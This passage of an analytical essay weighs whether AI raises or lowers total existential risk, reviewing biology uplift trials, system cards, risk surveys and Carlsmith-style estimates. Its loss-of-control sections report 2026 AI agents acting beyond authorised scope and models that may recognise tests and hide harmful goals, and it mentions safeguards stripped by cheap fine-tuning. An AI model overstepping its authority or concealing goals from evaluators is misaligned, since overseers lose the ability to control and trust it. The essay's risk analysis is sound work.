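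These tools and budgets don't show how many deaths AI would prevent in a real attack. A vaccine also has to be tested, manufactured and administered, and AI can speed up those steps only to a limited extent. The evidence on how AI could increase the danger is more detailed.

#### Beginners in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on this question, which ran from June to August 2025. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was harmless. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, and nobody told them which materials to use. All of them could search the internet, and half could also use the best large language models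 (the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to show whether AI helped. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

Other measures favoured AI slightly. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups nevertheless named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

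One explanation for the small effect is that beginners lack "tacit knowledge", the practical skill that comes from doing experiments. Another is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) tested these explanations using the participants' notebooks and chat records for one task. Participants in this task had to choose the right pieces of DNA and the right method for joining them before doing any laboratory work.

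The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right pieces, and only 12 of them succeeded. That made the practical work look like the main obstacle. According to the notebooks, many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method. Of those, 12 succeeded (41%), about twice the rate the original count implied.

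Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in 2025. If all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices and then succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. The true number would probably be lower, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, the trial's result can't be carried over to 2026 models.

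Studies by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also show a difference between older and newer systems. The company found no benefit from AI in a 2024 experiment on basic laboratory procedures. It later gave people up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored higher and made fewer serious errors than those with only the internet, according to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026). The two studies don't conflict, because a plan on paper is much easier to produce than a weapon.

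Beginners might not need much practical skill, though. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on about sixty years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest route to biological misuse takes only basic skills. The trial gives this some support, since five beginners completed the core tasks with only the internet to guide them. But they had a good laboratory and didn't need to work in secret.

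#### Experts and new pathogens

Even if AI could turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, that might matter less for existential risk than the trial's prominence suggests. A beginner who copied a known pathogen could cause a terrible outbreak, but no known pathogen has come close to ending humanity. A pathogen that could would probably have to be new, and designing it would take experts.

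AI companies make a similar distinction in their system cards, the documents in which they report safety tests of new models. Anthropic uses "CB-1" for the ability to help with known chemical or biological weapons and "CB-2" for the ability to help with new ones. In its system card, Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. The *Claude Fable 5* system card concludes that Mythos 5, a more capable model, doesn't cross the CB-2 threshold either, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also says that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help attackers who already have substantial resources, which is the statement in these documents most directly relevant to existential risk.

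It rests on limited testing. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the later Mythos 5.1, urges Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests, run larger studies with people and commission independent risk assessments. Its reviewers knew of no new automated CB-2 test since May 2026. OpenAI has also begun to test for expert-level abilities. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes one test in which the model must predict the results of 21 unpublished biology experiments and another in which it must carry out a simulated laboratory project.

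The misuse that Anthropic has detected also involves trained scientists. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (2026) describes five cases between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about dangerous strains of bird flu. Two others involved grant applications, one linked to a military institute and one from a state-associated laboratory. Anthropic judged that Claude gave the bird flu researcher only limited help, because the company's filters blocked access to its best models. The research also had legitimate uses, such as helping scientists recognise a natural strain that might cause a pandemic. In the military case, Claude refused, but this may not have prevented the applicant from getting help, because the intermediary service that sent the request could pass rejected prompts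 to more permissive models.

AI models designed for biological research may be more worrying than chatbots. According to Enikos' *New York Times* summary, the biologist Drew Endy told the newspaper that chatbots' net effect on biological risk is still "relatively limited". AI's effect may grow as the biological models improve. In August 2026, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute announced that such models had composed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. These viruses are harmless to people, but they show that AI can produce working viruses that never existed in nature. That is closer to what an existential pandemic would require than anything in the trial with beginners.

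#### One model, two uses

Protection and danger often come from the same AI system. In October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists tests of both medicinal chemistry and dangerous biological knowledge. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same underlying model as GPT-6 Astra. The differences are that GPT-Rosalind-6 refuses fewer questions and only approved organisations can use it.

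On a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model, refused 9.4% of the questions and answered 78.3% correctly. GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% and answered 63.3% correctly. OpenAI rates GPT-Rosalind-6 "High" for biological and chemical risk, one level below "Critical". The public is safer with the more restricted model only while it keeps refusing, and its refusals can change. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) notes that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days.

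Safeguards outside the model therefore matter too. In *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast from the policy research organisation RAND, the biologist Steph Guerra recommends several layers of protection, including restricting access to dangerous tools, screening orders for ingredients, detecting misuse and preparing to respond. The United States introduced rules on ordering synthetic DNA in 2026. Such rules would help whether or not an attacker used AI, but they count towards AI's net effect only if AI makes them work better.

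If AI made existential attacks 1.4 times as likely to succeed (the trial's estimate, used here for lack of a better one), Ord's figure of 3% would rise to 4.2%. AI-assisted defences would then have to prevent about 30% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed to bring the risk back to 3%. If they prevented 60%, AI would lower the risk to about 1.7%. No study has measured either number for attacks on this scale, and with plausible values AI could either raise or lower the risk.

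### Technologies nobody has invented yet

AI could also help people discover unknown dangers. Nielsen uses "recipe for ruin" to mean a cheap, simple technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90% of people. Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is roughly the claim that such technologies are possible. Nobody knows of one, but Nielsen discusses some candidates.

One is mirror bacteria, which scientists would build from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. Some scientists fear that immune systems wouldn't recognise these bacteria and that they could spread through the whole biosphere. Another is a nuclear weapon that small groups could build. Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, believed that a very simple bomb was possible, though the material for it remains hard to get. The world may be able to avoid nuclear war with fewer than ten nuclear powers, but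 probably not with thousands.

Superintelligence might uncover such recipes within years instead of centuries, and reduce the skill needed to use them. Few people want to end the world, but some have. In the 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 members, some with scientific training, and its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons.

Nielsen argues that making AI obedient or well-intentioned doesn't remove this danger. The same understanding of nature can lead to both medicines and weapons, as it did with quantum mechanics, so people will keep building AI that seeks the truth without restrictions. Armies won't accept a censored version, and safeguards are cheap to remove. In one study, a few hundred dollars of extra training made a publicly available model much more helpful with dangerous biology. Nielsen also thinks research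 on aligning AI with human goals may do harm by making AI easier to sell, which speeds up its development.

He recognises that societies usually deal with new dangers as they appear. They have done so for thousands of inventions, and they protected the ozone layer by treaty. He worries that AI will make discoveries too quickly for this to keep working. But scientists working towards mirror bacteria recognised the danger before it appeared, published a warning in 2024 and abandoned the work. AI could help researchers notice such problems earlier and more often, though this would only help if they were willing to stop.

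AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* includes the objection that this kind of argument gives reason to think catastrophe more likely, but not massively so. Nielsen's argument works only if a recipe for ruin exists, AI finds it before anyone finds a defence, and somebody uses it. He admits he can't prove that such a recipe exists. He thinks it likely, but an acquaintance whose judgement he respects thinks it extremely unlikely.

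Nielsen also goes too far in treating alignment as irrelevant. If one careful organisation had the only superintelligence, and that superintelligence reliably refused to search for weapons, some recipes might stay undiscovered. Nielsen would reply that other groups will soon build their own. That is a reason to limit who can build superintelligence, but such limits create a different danger by concentrating power.

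The category is large enough to matter. Ord's estimates for other dangers from human activity, including unforeseen ones but excluding engineered pandemics, total about 5% for the century. If AI raised or lowered that risk by a tenth, total existential risk would change by about half a percentage point.

### Loss of control

A world without advanced AI can't lose control to it, so compared with that world, AI can only add to this risk. AI can monitor other AI systems or help researchers make them safe, but this lowers total risk only compared with a world that builds advanced AI without such help.

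AI Impacts collects several arguments that people might lose control to AI. One is that humans dominate other species mainly because of their intelligence, so more intelligent systems might come to dominate humans. People could also lose control without any conflict, if they hand more and more decisions to machines because the machines decide better. One counterargument is that people don't seem to lose power by owning software that outperforms them, such as a calculator. But unlike calculators, the AI agents that companies are building are meant to pursue goals over long periods with little supervision.

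Another objection is that an AI with an ordinary goal has no reason to exterminate people. If it runs a steel factory and wants to maximise profit, killing everyone would be difficult and would leave it without customers. Taking over a mine, or even a country, would serve it better. This makes extinction less likely, but it doesn't necessarily make existential catastrophe less likely. An AI powerful enough to enslave part of humanity would have a reason to disempower the rest, who might otherwise shut it down or build a rival. Humanity could then survive indefinitely but lose nearly all of its potential, which would still be an existential catastrophe.

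In 2026, AI agents from more than one company acted outside their authorised scope, and in September Anthropic disclosed its fourth hacking incident of this kind, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). These incidents show that developers can't yet rely on agents to stay within their instructions, but not that an agent seeks power or could keep it. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own initiative.

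Developers give their current models fairly reassuring assessments. Anthropic rates the alignment risk from Claude Opus 5 as "very low". Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) calls it "very unlikely" that a model has seriously harmful goals in most situations and that nobody has noticed. It gives four reasons, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the current models' training methods, and tests of their behaviour. Each reason alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

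Four moderately strong reasons make a strong case only if they are independent. A model that could hide its goals from one kind of test might also hide them from the others. The report lists related limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that their abilities may change suddenly as they grow. The report is also Anthropic's judgement of its own models. For these reasons, a finding of low risk from today's models is weak evidence about superintelligence, which would pose most of the existential risk from loss of control.

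### Permanent concentration of power

Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. AI Impacts observes that large projects have required many people's cooperation, which hinders those that most people would refuse to join. It is discussing attempts to destroy the world, but the point applies equally to a coup. If AI could do the work of an army and a civil service, a small group could seize a country without persuading many others to help. The group could also keep power after its founders died, because an AI enforcing its rule would not need a successor.

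The group might have good intentions. AI Impacts gives the example of a utilitarian and a Christian who work together to reduce poverty. With vastly more power, the utilitarian might replace people with machines that produce pleasure as efficiently as possible, and the Christian might devote most of the world's resources to glorifying God. Each would regard the other's ideal world as a catastrophe. People with incompatible ideals have often shared a country, but usually because none could impose their will on the rest.

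AI could also protect against tyranny. Courts, journalists and opposition parties could use it to examine government records and expose corruption. If countries had similar AI systems, they could prevent any one of them from dominating the world. This protection depends on who has access to AI, and how soon. A lead of a few months might be enough for one group to shut the others out.

Direct evidence is scarce because no government has yet had AI that could replace its own supporters, but there are early signs of political misuse. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the people Anthropic caught misusing its models included spyware vendors and state-sponsored propagandists. Spyware and propaganda can help a regime survive without making it permanent. Forethought estimates that permanent political arrangements are at least as likely as extinction this century.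 If that is correct, this is one of the largest entries in the count, though some of those arrangements might be good.

Controllable AI could also make this hazard worse. The more reliably an AI followed orders, the more useful it would be to a dictator. Restricting superintelligence to a few trusted organisations would reduce the danger from recipes for ruin, but would give those organisations more power than anyone has had before.

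In the table, AI is controllable if it reliably does what its operators intend, whether or not those intentions are good. The third column applies the threshold of 0.1 percentage points.

| Hazard | Direction of AI's effect | Large enough to count? | Strength of evidence | Dependence on AI being controllable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and supervolcanoes | Slightly down | Probably not | Fairly good that the risk is small, weak on AI's help | Low, since people could check and carry out the plans |
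| Climate change | Unclear | Probably not | Some useful tools, little on the overall effect | Low |
| Natural pandemics | Down | Probably not | Useful tools, but little bearing on extinction | Low |
| Nuclear war | Either | Borderline directly, yes if war would make later AI more dangerous | Weak, mostly argument and analogy | High if AI advises governments or controls weapons |
| Engineered pandemics | Either | Yes | The most detailed, but mainly on beginners, tests and known weapons | Mixed, since defenders and attackers both need AI that cooperates |
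| Technologies not yet invented | Either, probably up if discoveries outpace defences | Yes | Weak, mostly argument and a few historical cases | High for protection, but controllable AI can still help attackers |
| Loss of control | Up, compared with no advanced AI | Yes | Incidents and company assessments for current models, only argument for superintelligence | Complete |
| Permanent concentration of power | Either, more likely up | Yes | Weak, with early signs of misuse | Reversed, since control by a few people is the danger |

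## Do existing estimates show whether the total goes up or down?

Existing estimates don't show whether AI raises or lowers total existential risk, because almost nobody has asked forecasters what the total would be without AI. Most published figures give either the risk from AI alone or the total risk in the future forecasters expect, which includes AI. These figures can still show how much AI would have to reduce other risks to offset the risk it adds.

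### Ord's table and the 2022 tournament

Ord published the best-known estimates in *The Precipice* in 2020. Each is his own judgement of the chance that a danger causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years.

| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Stellar explosions | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
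| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| AI whose goals conflict with humanity's | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

He warned that any of these estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. If the dangers are independent, the rows combine to 17.8%, slightly more than the total of one in six (16.7%), but that gap is much smaller than his margin of error.

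In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with very good records in forecasting contests. Participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median expert gave 6% for extinction from any cause and 3% for extinction caused by AI. The median superforecaster gave 1% and 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but the two groups' estimates hardly moved closer.

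Medians also don't show how much individuals disagreed. Excluding a few people who answered zero, the middle 90% of the estimates for AI ranged from less than one in a million to 37%.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has asked many more people, but only about AI. According to its *FAQ*, it surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Other researchers still mostly compare their results with the 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). That round covered 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 gave a probability, with no time limit, for "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers.

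Small changes in the survey's wording changed the answers a lot. Another group of respondents estimated the chance that a human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Their median was 10%, twice the first group's, even though loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause it. The survey's forecasts of progress also depended on wording. Researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the date for even odds was 2116.

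In 2022, AI Impacts also asked respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median respondent gave 5% to "extremely bad", for which the example was human extinction. These answers resemble a cost-benefit analysis more than a net estimate of existential risk, because a respondent who expected AI to cure cancer could count that as extremely good, and nobody had to say whether humanity would have been safer without AI.

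Estimates depend at least as much on who answers as on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending a discussion of the subject at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% beforehand, when asked a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting for leaders in existential-risk and AI-safety work gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 from any cause. People who think the danger is tiny seldom work on it or attend events about it, so both groups' estimates probably lean high. Surveys of AI researchers may lean the other way, since they may attract people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out.

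*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) collected answers to the AI Impacts question from 241 models made by 33 developers. Their estimate of 10% is twice the researchers' median, but the models learned from much the same text, including Ord's estimate of one in ten, so their answers are closer to a single opinion than to 241 independent ones.

### Estimates built from steps

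Two other estimates divide the question into parts. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers only catastrophes by 2070 in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have. He gives each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building powerful AI that plans and understands its strategic situation becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
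| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the AI seeks power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the steps gives about 5%. When he tried low and high values, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. By May 2022 he had raised his own estimate to more than 10%. He is cautious about his own judgment because detailed stories about the future usually turn out wrong, and because most of the people he discusses AI risk with worry about it.

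In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from four ways humanity could survive: AI never becomes extremely powerful because the science is too hard; humanity bans the research; powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity; or people reliably detect and disable any AI that threatens them. They see serious difficulties with all four. AI can help to improve AI, which makes a scientific barrier less likely. A ban has to hold in every country, though each would gain by breaking it. AI and people may compete for resources. Human overseers make mistakes, and small risks accumulate over thousands of years.

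Humanity is destroyed only if all four ways of surviving fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, the risk is 6.25%. At 90% each it is 66%, and at 10% it is one in ten thousand, so the highest of these estimates is 6,561 times the lowest. Cappelen and colleagues also consider someone who gives each way of surviving a 5% to 25% chance, and they put the resulting risk at roughly 24% to 81%. The 24% seems to be a mistake, since four failures at 75% each give 32%. They conclude that the risk is at least 5% over a few thousand years. Their definition of destruction includes a drastic, lasting fall in population and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not political rule by AI that leaves people free in their private lives.

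These totals include the chance that nobody builds powerful AI, which makes them too low for a net estimate. The risk that belongs in the formula is the risk if advanced AI is built. For Carlsmith, that means dropping the first two steps, which raises his 5% to almost 10%. The same correction to the examples in *AI Survival Stories* gives:

| Imagined forecaster | Chance that AI destroys humanity | Chance that extremely powerful AI emerges | Chance of destruction if it emerges |
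|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.01% | 1% | 1% |
| Moderate optimist | 6.25% | 25% | 25% |
| Expects AI with safe goals | 21.6% | 72% | 30% |
| Expects a ban | 47.9% | 66.5% | 72% |
| Pessimist | 65.6% | 81% | 81% |

The moderate optimist gives AI only a 6.25% chance of destroying humanity, but four-fifths of her confidence that it won't comes from expecting that powerful AI won't exist. If it does, she thinks the chance is one in four. Ord has explained his one-in-ten estimate in a similar way, as roughly an even chance that AI surpasses humanity this century and a one-in-five chance that humanity then loses control of its future.

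The long horizon in *AI Survival Stories*, by contrast, leaves more room for AI to lower the total. If everything except AI carried a risk of only 1% a century, the risk over 3,000 years would be 26%. An AI that removed all of it would roughly offset the moderate optimist's 25% risk from AI. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that sophisticated AI may make destruction by other means less likely, but they don't estimate by how much, and they leave readers to add in the other dangers.

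### How much protection would AI have to provide?

Ord's figures are for a century in which AI may well arrive, so his table doesn't give the total risk without AI. Subtracting the AI row to get that total, as some people do, assumes that AI wouldn't affect the risk from pandemics, war or anything else, which is one of the points in dispute.

A safer use of the figures is to work out what would have to be true for AI to break even. Write R for total risk, *a* for the risk from AI and *o* for all other risks together, all in a world with AI. If the risks are independent, then

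o = 1 − (1 − R)/(1 − a)

With Ord's figures, the combined risk from sources other than AI, *o*, is 1 − 0.833/0.9, or 7.4%. AI breaks even if the total risk without it would also have been 16.7%, which means the other risks would have to be 16.7/7.4, or 2.25, times as high without AI.

| Estimate | Total | From AI | Everything else | How many times higher everything else would have to be without AI | Share of the other danger AI would have to remove |
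|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe within a hundred years | 16.7% | 10% | 7.4% | 2.25 | 56% |
| 2022 experts, extinction by 2100 | 6% | 3% | 3.1% | 1.9 | 48% |
| 2022 superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 1% | 0.38% | 0.62% | 1.6 | 38% |

The superforecasters thought AI was much less dangerous than the experts did, but they also thought everything else was less dangerous, so the share of other danger that AI would have to remove is only slightly smaller on their estimates. In every row, that share is between a third and three-fifths within the century. In Ord's table, nearly all of the other danger comes from engineered pandemics and from technologies that people have yet to invent or understand. The evidence doesn't settle whether AI would reduce those dangers at all, let alone by half, though none of the figures rules out a reduction that large.

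The factors are rough. Using Ord's separate rows instead of his rounded total gives 8.7% for the other risks and a factor of about 2. In the tournament, the median answers about AI and about the total may come from different people, so the 3.1% may not be anyone's estimate. Ord counts a permanent dictatorship as a catastrophe, while the tournament counted only extinction. The factors also treat the forecasts as though AI were certain to arrive. If AI does arrive and carries Ord's one-in-five risk, total risk is 26%, and the other risks would have to be 3.5 times as high without AI to equal that.

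Estimates that stop in about 2100 are biased against AI because they leave out any protection it provides later. Suppose that other risks would stay at 7.4% a century without AI, and that AI adds a one-off 10% risk this century but cuts the other risks to 3.7% a century from 2100 onwards. A forecast to 2100 would show only the harm, but by about 2370 the protection would have offset the added risk.

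### Fast AI compared with slow AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) comes closest to measuring a net effect. Between May and June 2026, its panel estimated the chance of a global catastrophe (over a tenth of the world's population dying within five years) under two scenarios. In one, AI progress is slow and AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the other, progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

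| Median expert forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI-related catastrophe, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The institute also calculated AI's share of each expert's total risk, and the median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. If the 2% risk from AI with slow progress is 30% of the total, that total is about 7%. Moving from slow to rapid progress would then roughly double the risk of a global catastrophe.

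The median expert doesn't seem to expect faster AI to give much protection from other risks, either. Those risks are about 5% in the slow world and 5.6% in the rapid one. For the slow world to be as dangerous overall as the rapid one, its non-AI risks would have to be about 13%.

This is evidence that experts expect faster AI to be more dangerous, but it isn't an estimate of AI's net effect on existential risk. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity might not be existential, since more than seven billion people would be left to recover from it. The comparison is also between faster and slower AI, not with a world without AI. The 7% total comes from dividing one median by another, which can be misleading.

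Answers to the question may also mix risks that rapid AI progress would cause with risks that would only accompany it. For example, governments racing for military advantage might produce both rapid progress and a higher risk of war. A panel member who imagines a world with rapid progress may therefore imagine a more hostile one, and give it a higher risk for reasons that slowing AI wouldn't change.

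AI's share of total risk is even easier to misread. Some panel members attributed most of the risk to AI because they thought it was becoming so involved in everything that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others counted pandemics and wars as separate dangers. The two groups could be labelling the same deaths differently. AI could also account for two-thirds of the risk and still make the world safer, as long as the total without it would have been higher than 15%.

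If AI progressed rapidly, the panel's median expert also gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Without any assumption about AI, the median expert expected little change. Authoritarian governments sometimes fall, so this forecast is about a risk factor rather than permanent dictatorship.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a different baseline: a world that takes practical precautions with AI. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI, once for that world and once for business as usual. Under business as usual, they thought 18 of the 24 had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. With precautions, the number fell to five, including dangerous capabilities and the centralisation of power. This comparison is useful for a regulator, but a catastrophe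 in the study need not be existential, since it could be a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts also rated only the harms of AI, so the result doesn't measure AI's effect on other dangers.

### Reassessing the figures

One critic of *The Precipice* argues that Ord greatly overestimates both of his largest specific risks. For an engineered pandemic to cause extinction, the critic says, a deadly enough pathogen would have to be biologically possible, somebody would have to be able to design it and want to release it, and governments and doctors everywhere would have to fail to stop it. Ebola kills up to about 90% of the people it infects in some outbreaks, but if about 7,000 survivors are enough to continue the species, a pathogen would have to cause the deaths of more than 99.9999% of humanity. Its designers would also need to test it on many people without anyone noticing.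 The critic adds that as biotechnology spreads, many more people will use it to prevent disease than to cause it.

These are good reasons to doubt that a pandemic alone would kill everyone. They are weaker against Ord's broader estimate, which includes permanent collapses that leave survivors. The critic considers a war or famine after the pandemic unlikely, partly because each survivor would have more stored food. That food would help for a year or two, but survivors would still need to grow more.

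Lower estimates don't automatically favour AI. What matters is whether they reduce the danger from AI by more than the danger it could prevent:

| Change to Ord's figures | From AI | Everything else | How many times higher everything else would have to be without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 7.4% | 2.25 |
| No existential risk from engineered pandemics | 10% | 4.2% | 3.3 |
| AI risk of 1% | 1% | 7.4% | 1.1 |
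| Both | 1% | 4.2% | 1.2 |

If engineered pandemics can't end humanity, the case for AI as a protector is weaker, because there is less for it to protect against.

Other critics focus on AI. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions the reasoning behind the middle steps of Carlsmith's argument. Power would help an AI achieve almost any goal, but it doesn't follow that the AI would seek power, let alone enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Examples of AI systems learning the wrong goal usually involve simple programs, such as one that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests.

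Thorstad is right that small errors in an AI's goals don't show that it would sacrifice humanity. He gives weaker evidence that language models understand morality well enough to avoid such errors. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it gave sensible reasons for refusing. But a model can explain why something is wrong and still do it while working on a task, and in 2026 several AI agents went beyond what their developers had authorised. If his argument justified halving both Carlsmith's third and fourth probabilities, the 5% estimate would fall to 1.3%.

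Some readers think 5% is already much too low. In a discussion of Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one pointed out that a 5% risk means being 95% confident that no such catastrophe will happen by 2070, which seemed to them an "awful lot of confidence". Splitting an argument into many steps can also push the estimate down, because people are reluctant to give any single step a probability close to 100%. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem and gives a three-step version that also comes to about 5%, though he had already been thinking in terms of the longer version for some time.

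*'Dissolving' AI Risk* argues against relying on a single figure. Its author asked 42 people about a version of Carlsmith's steps. Multiplying their average answers gave a risk of 18.7%, but accounting for how widely the answers varied gave a best estimate of 1.6%, with a better than even chance that the true risk is below 3%.

A simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. Each step's average probability is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. But there is a one-in-four chance that both probabilities are low and the risk is 1%, an even chance that only one is low and the risk is 9%, and a one-in-four chance that both are high and the risk is 81%. The risk is therefore probably 9% or less, even though the average is 25%. Someone deciding whether to accept the gamble should use the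 average, so the essay's 1.6% shouldn't replace the higher figure in a net estimate. The essay makes a better case for research into whether the actual probabilities are low or high.

Its survey also shows a problem with combining published figures. Some respondents estimated the risk from AI on the assumption that nothing else would end humanity first, and others didn't. The author thinks this made the average answer slightly too high. In a survey meant to compare AI with other dangers, the same inconsistency could determine the result.

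### What a survey would have to ask

The Forecasting Research Institute plans to devote its next survey to AI's benefits. If these turn out to be higher incomes and better medicine, the answers won't help with the net effect. To measure that, a survey would need to get the following from each participant:

1. The chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if advanced AI arrives by, say, 2040.
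2. The same chance if an unforeseen technical obstacle prevents anyone from building advanced AI before 2100, and nothing else about the world changes. A ban or a war would change the other dangers too.
3. The same chance if advanced AI arrives twenty years later, and if it arrives by 2040 but governments require much more testing.
4. All of these again for a longer period, such as the next five hundred years.
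5. A breakdown by cause in each case, with a rule that a pandemic started by people using AI counts as a pandemic.

The researchers would also have to tell participants whether replacement by flourishing AI counts as a catastrophe. Asking some participants the first two questions in the opposite order would show whether the order affects the answers.

Whoever publishes the results should then report the difference between each person's own answers, as well as the difference between the medians. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% risk with AI and 12% without it, a second gives 4% and 5%, and a third gives 30% and 8%. The median is 10% with AI and 8% without, which suggests that forecasters expect AI to raise the risk, but two of the three expect AI to lower it.

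## Can anyone know whether AI raises or lowers the total?

### Cowen's claim

Even a well-designed survey would only collect opinions. In a November 2023 Bloomberg column, republished by Advisor Perspectives, the economist Tyler Cowen called AI "more likely to lower than to raise net existential risks", but conceded that nobody has a scientific way to measure whether the total goes up or down. He preferred a world with more intelligence and science to one with less.

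Cowen argues that humanity already faces many existential risks, such as supervolcanoes, asteroids and nuclear war, that limiting them takes better science, and that AI improves science. On Ord's estimates, those three dangers together carry an existential risk of only about 0.11% this century, so an AI that eliminated all of them would offset only about that much risk from AI itself. Cowen thinks AI is no more dangerous than the other items on his list. If he is right, AI could easily lower the total risk, but this conclusion depends mostly on a premise his opponents dispute.

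It is also doubtful that better science would lower existential risk. Ord estimates the risk from natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes at about 0.01% a century, and the risk from all hazards at 16.7%. Nearly all of the difference comes from things people have invented or might invent. Science has greatly improved health and wealth, but on these figures it has so far created far more existential risk than it has removed. AI might reverse that pattern, but a general preference for science is no evidence that it will.

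Cowen accepts that AI could help terrorists make a bioweapon, but points out that the internet had already raised this worry. He is right to count only the risk that AI adds. The cures and defences he hopes for should be counted the same way, since medicine would improve without AI too. He also objects that the pessimists have no large body of peer-reviewed research behind them, but his own claim about the net effect lacks one too.

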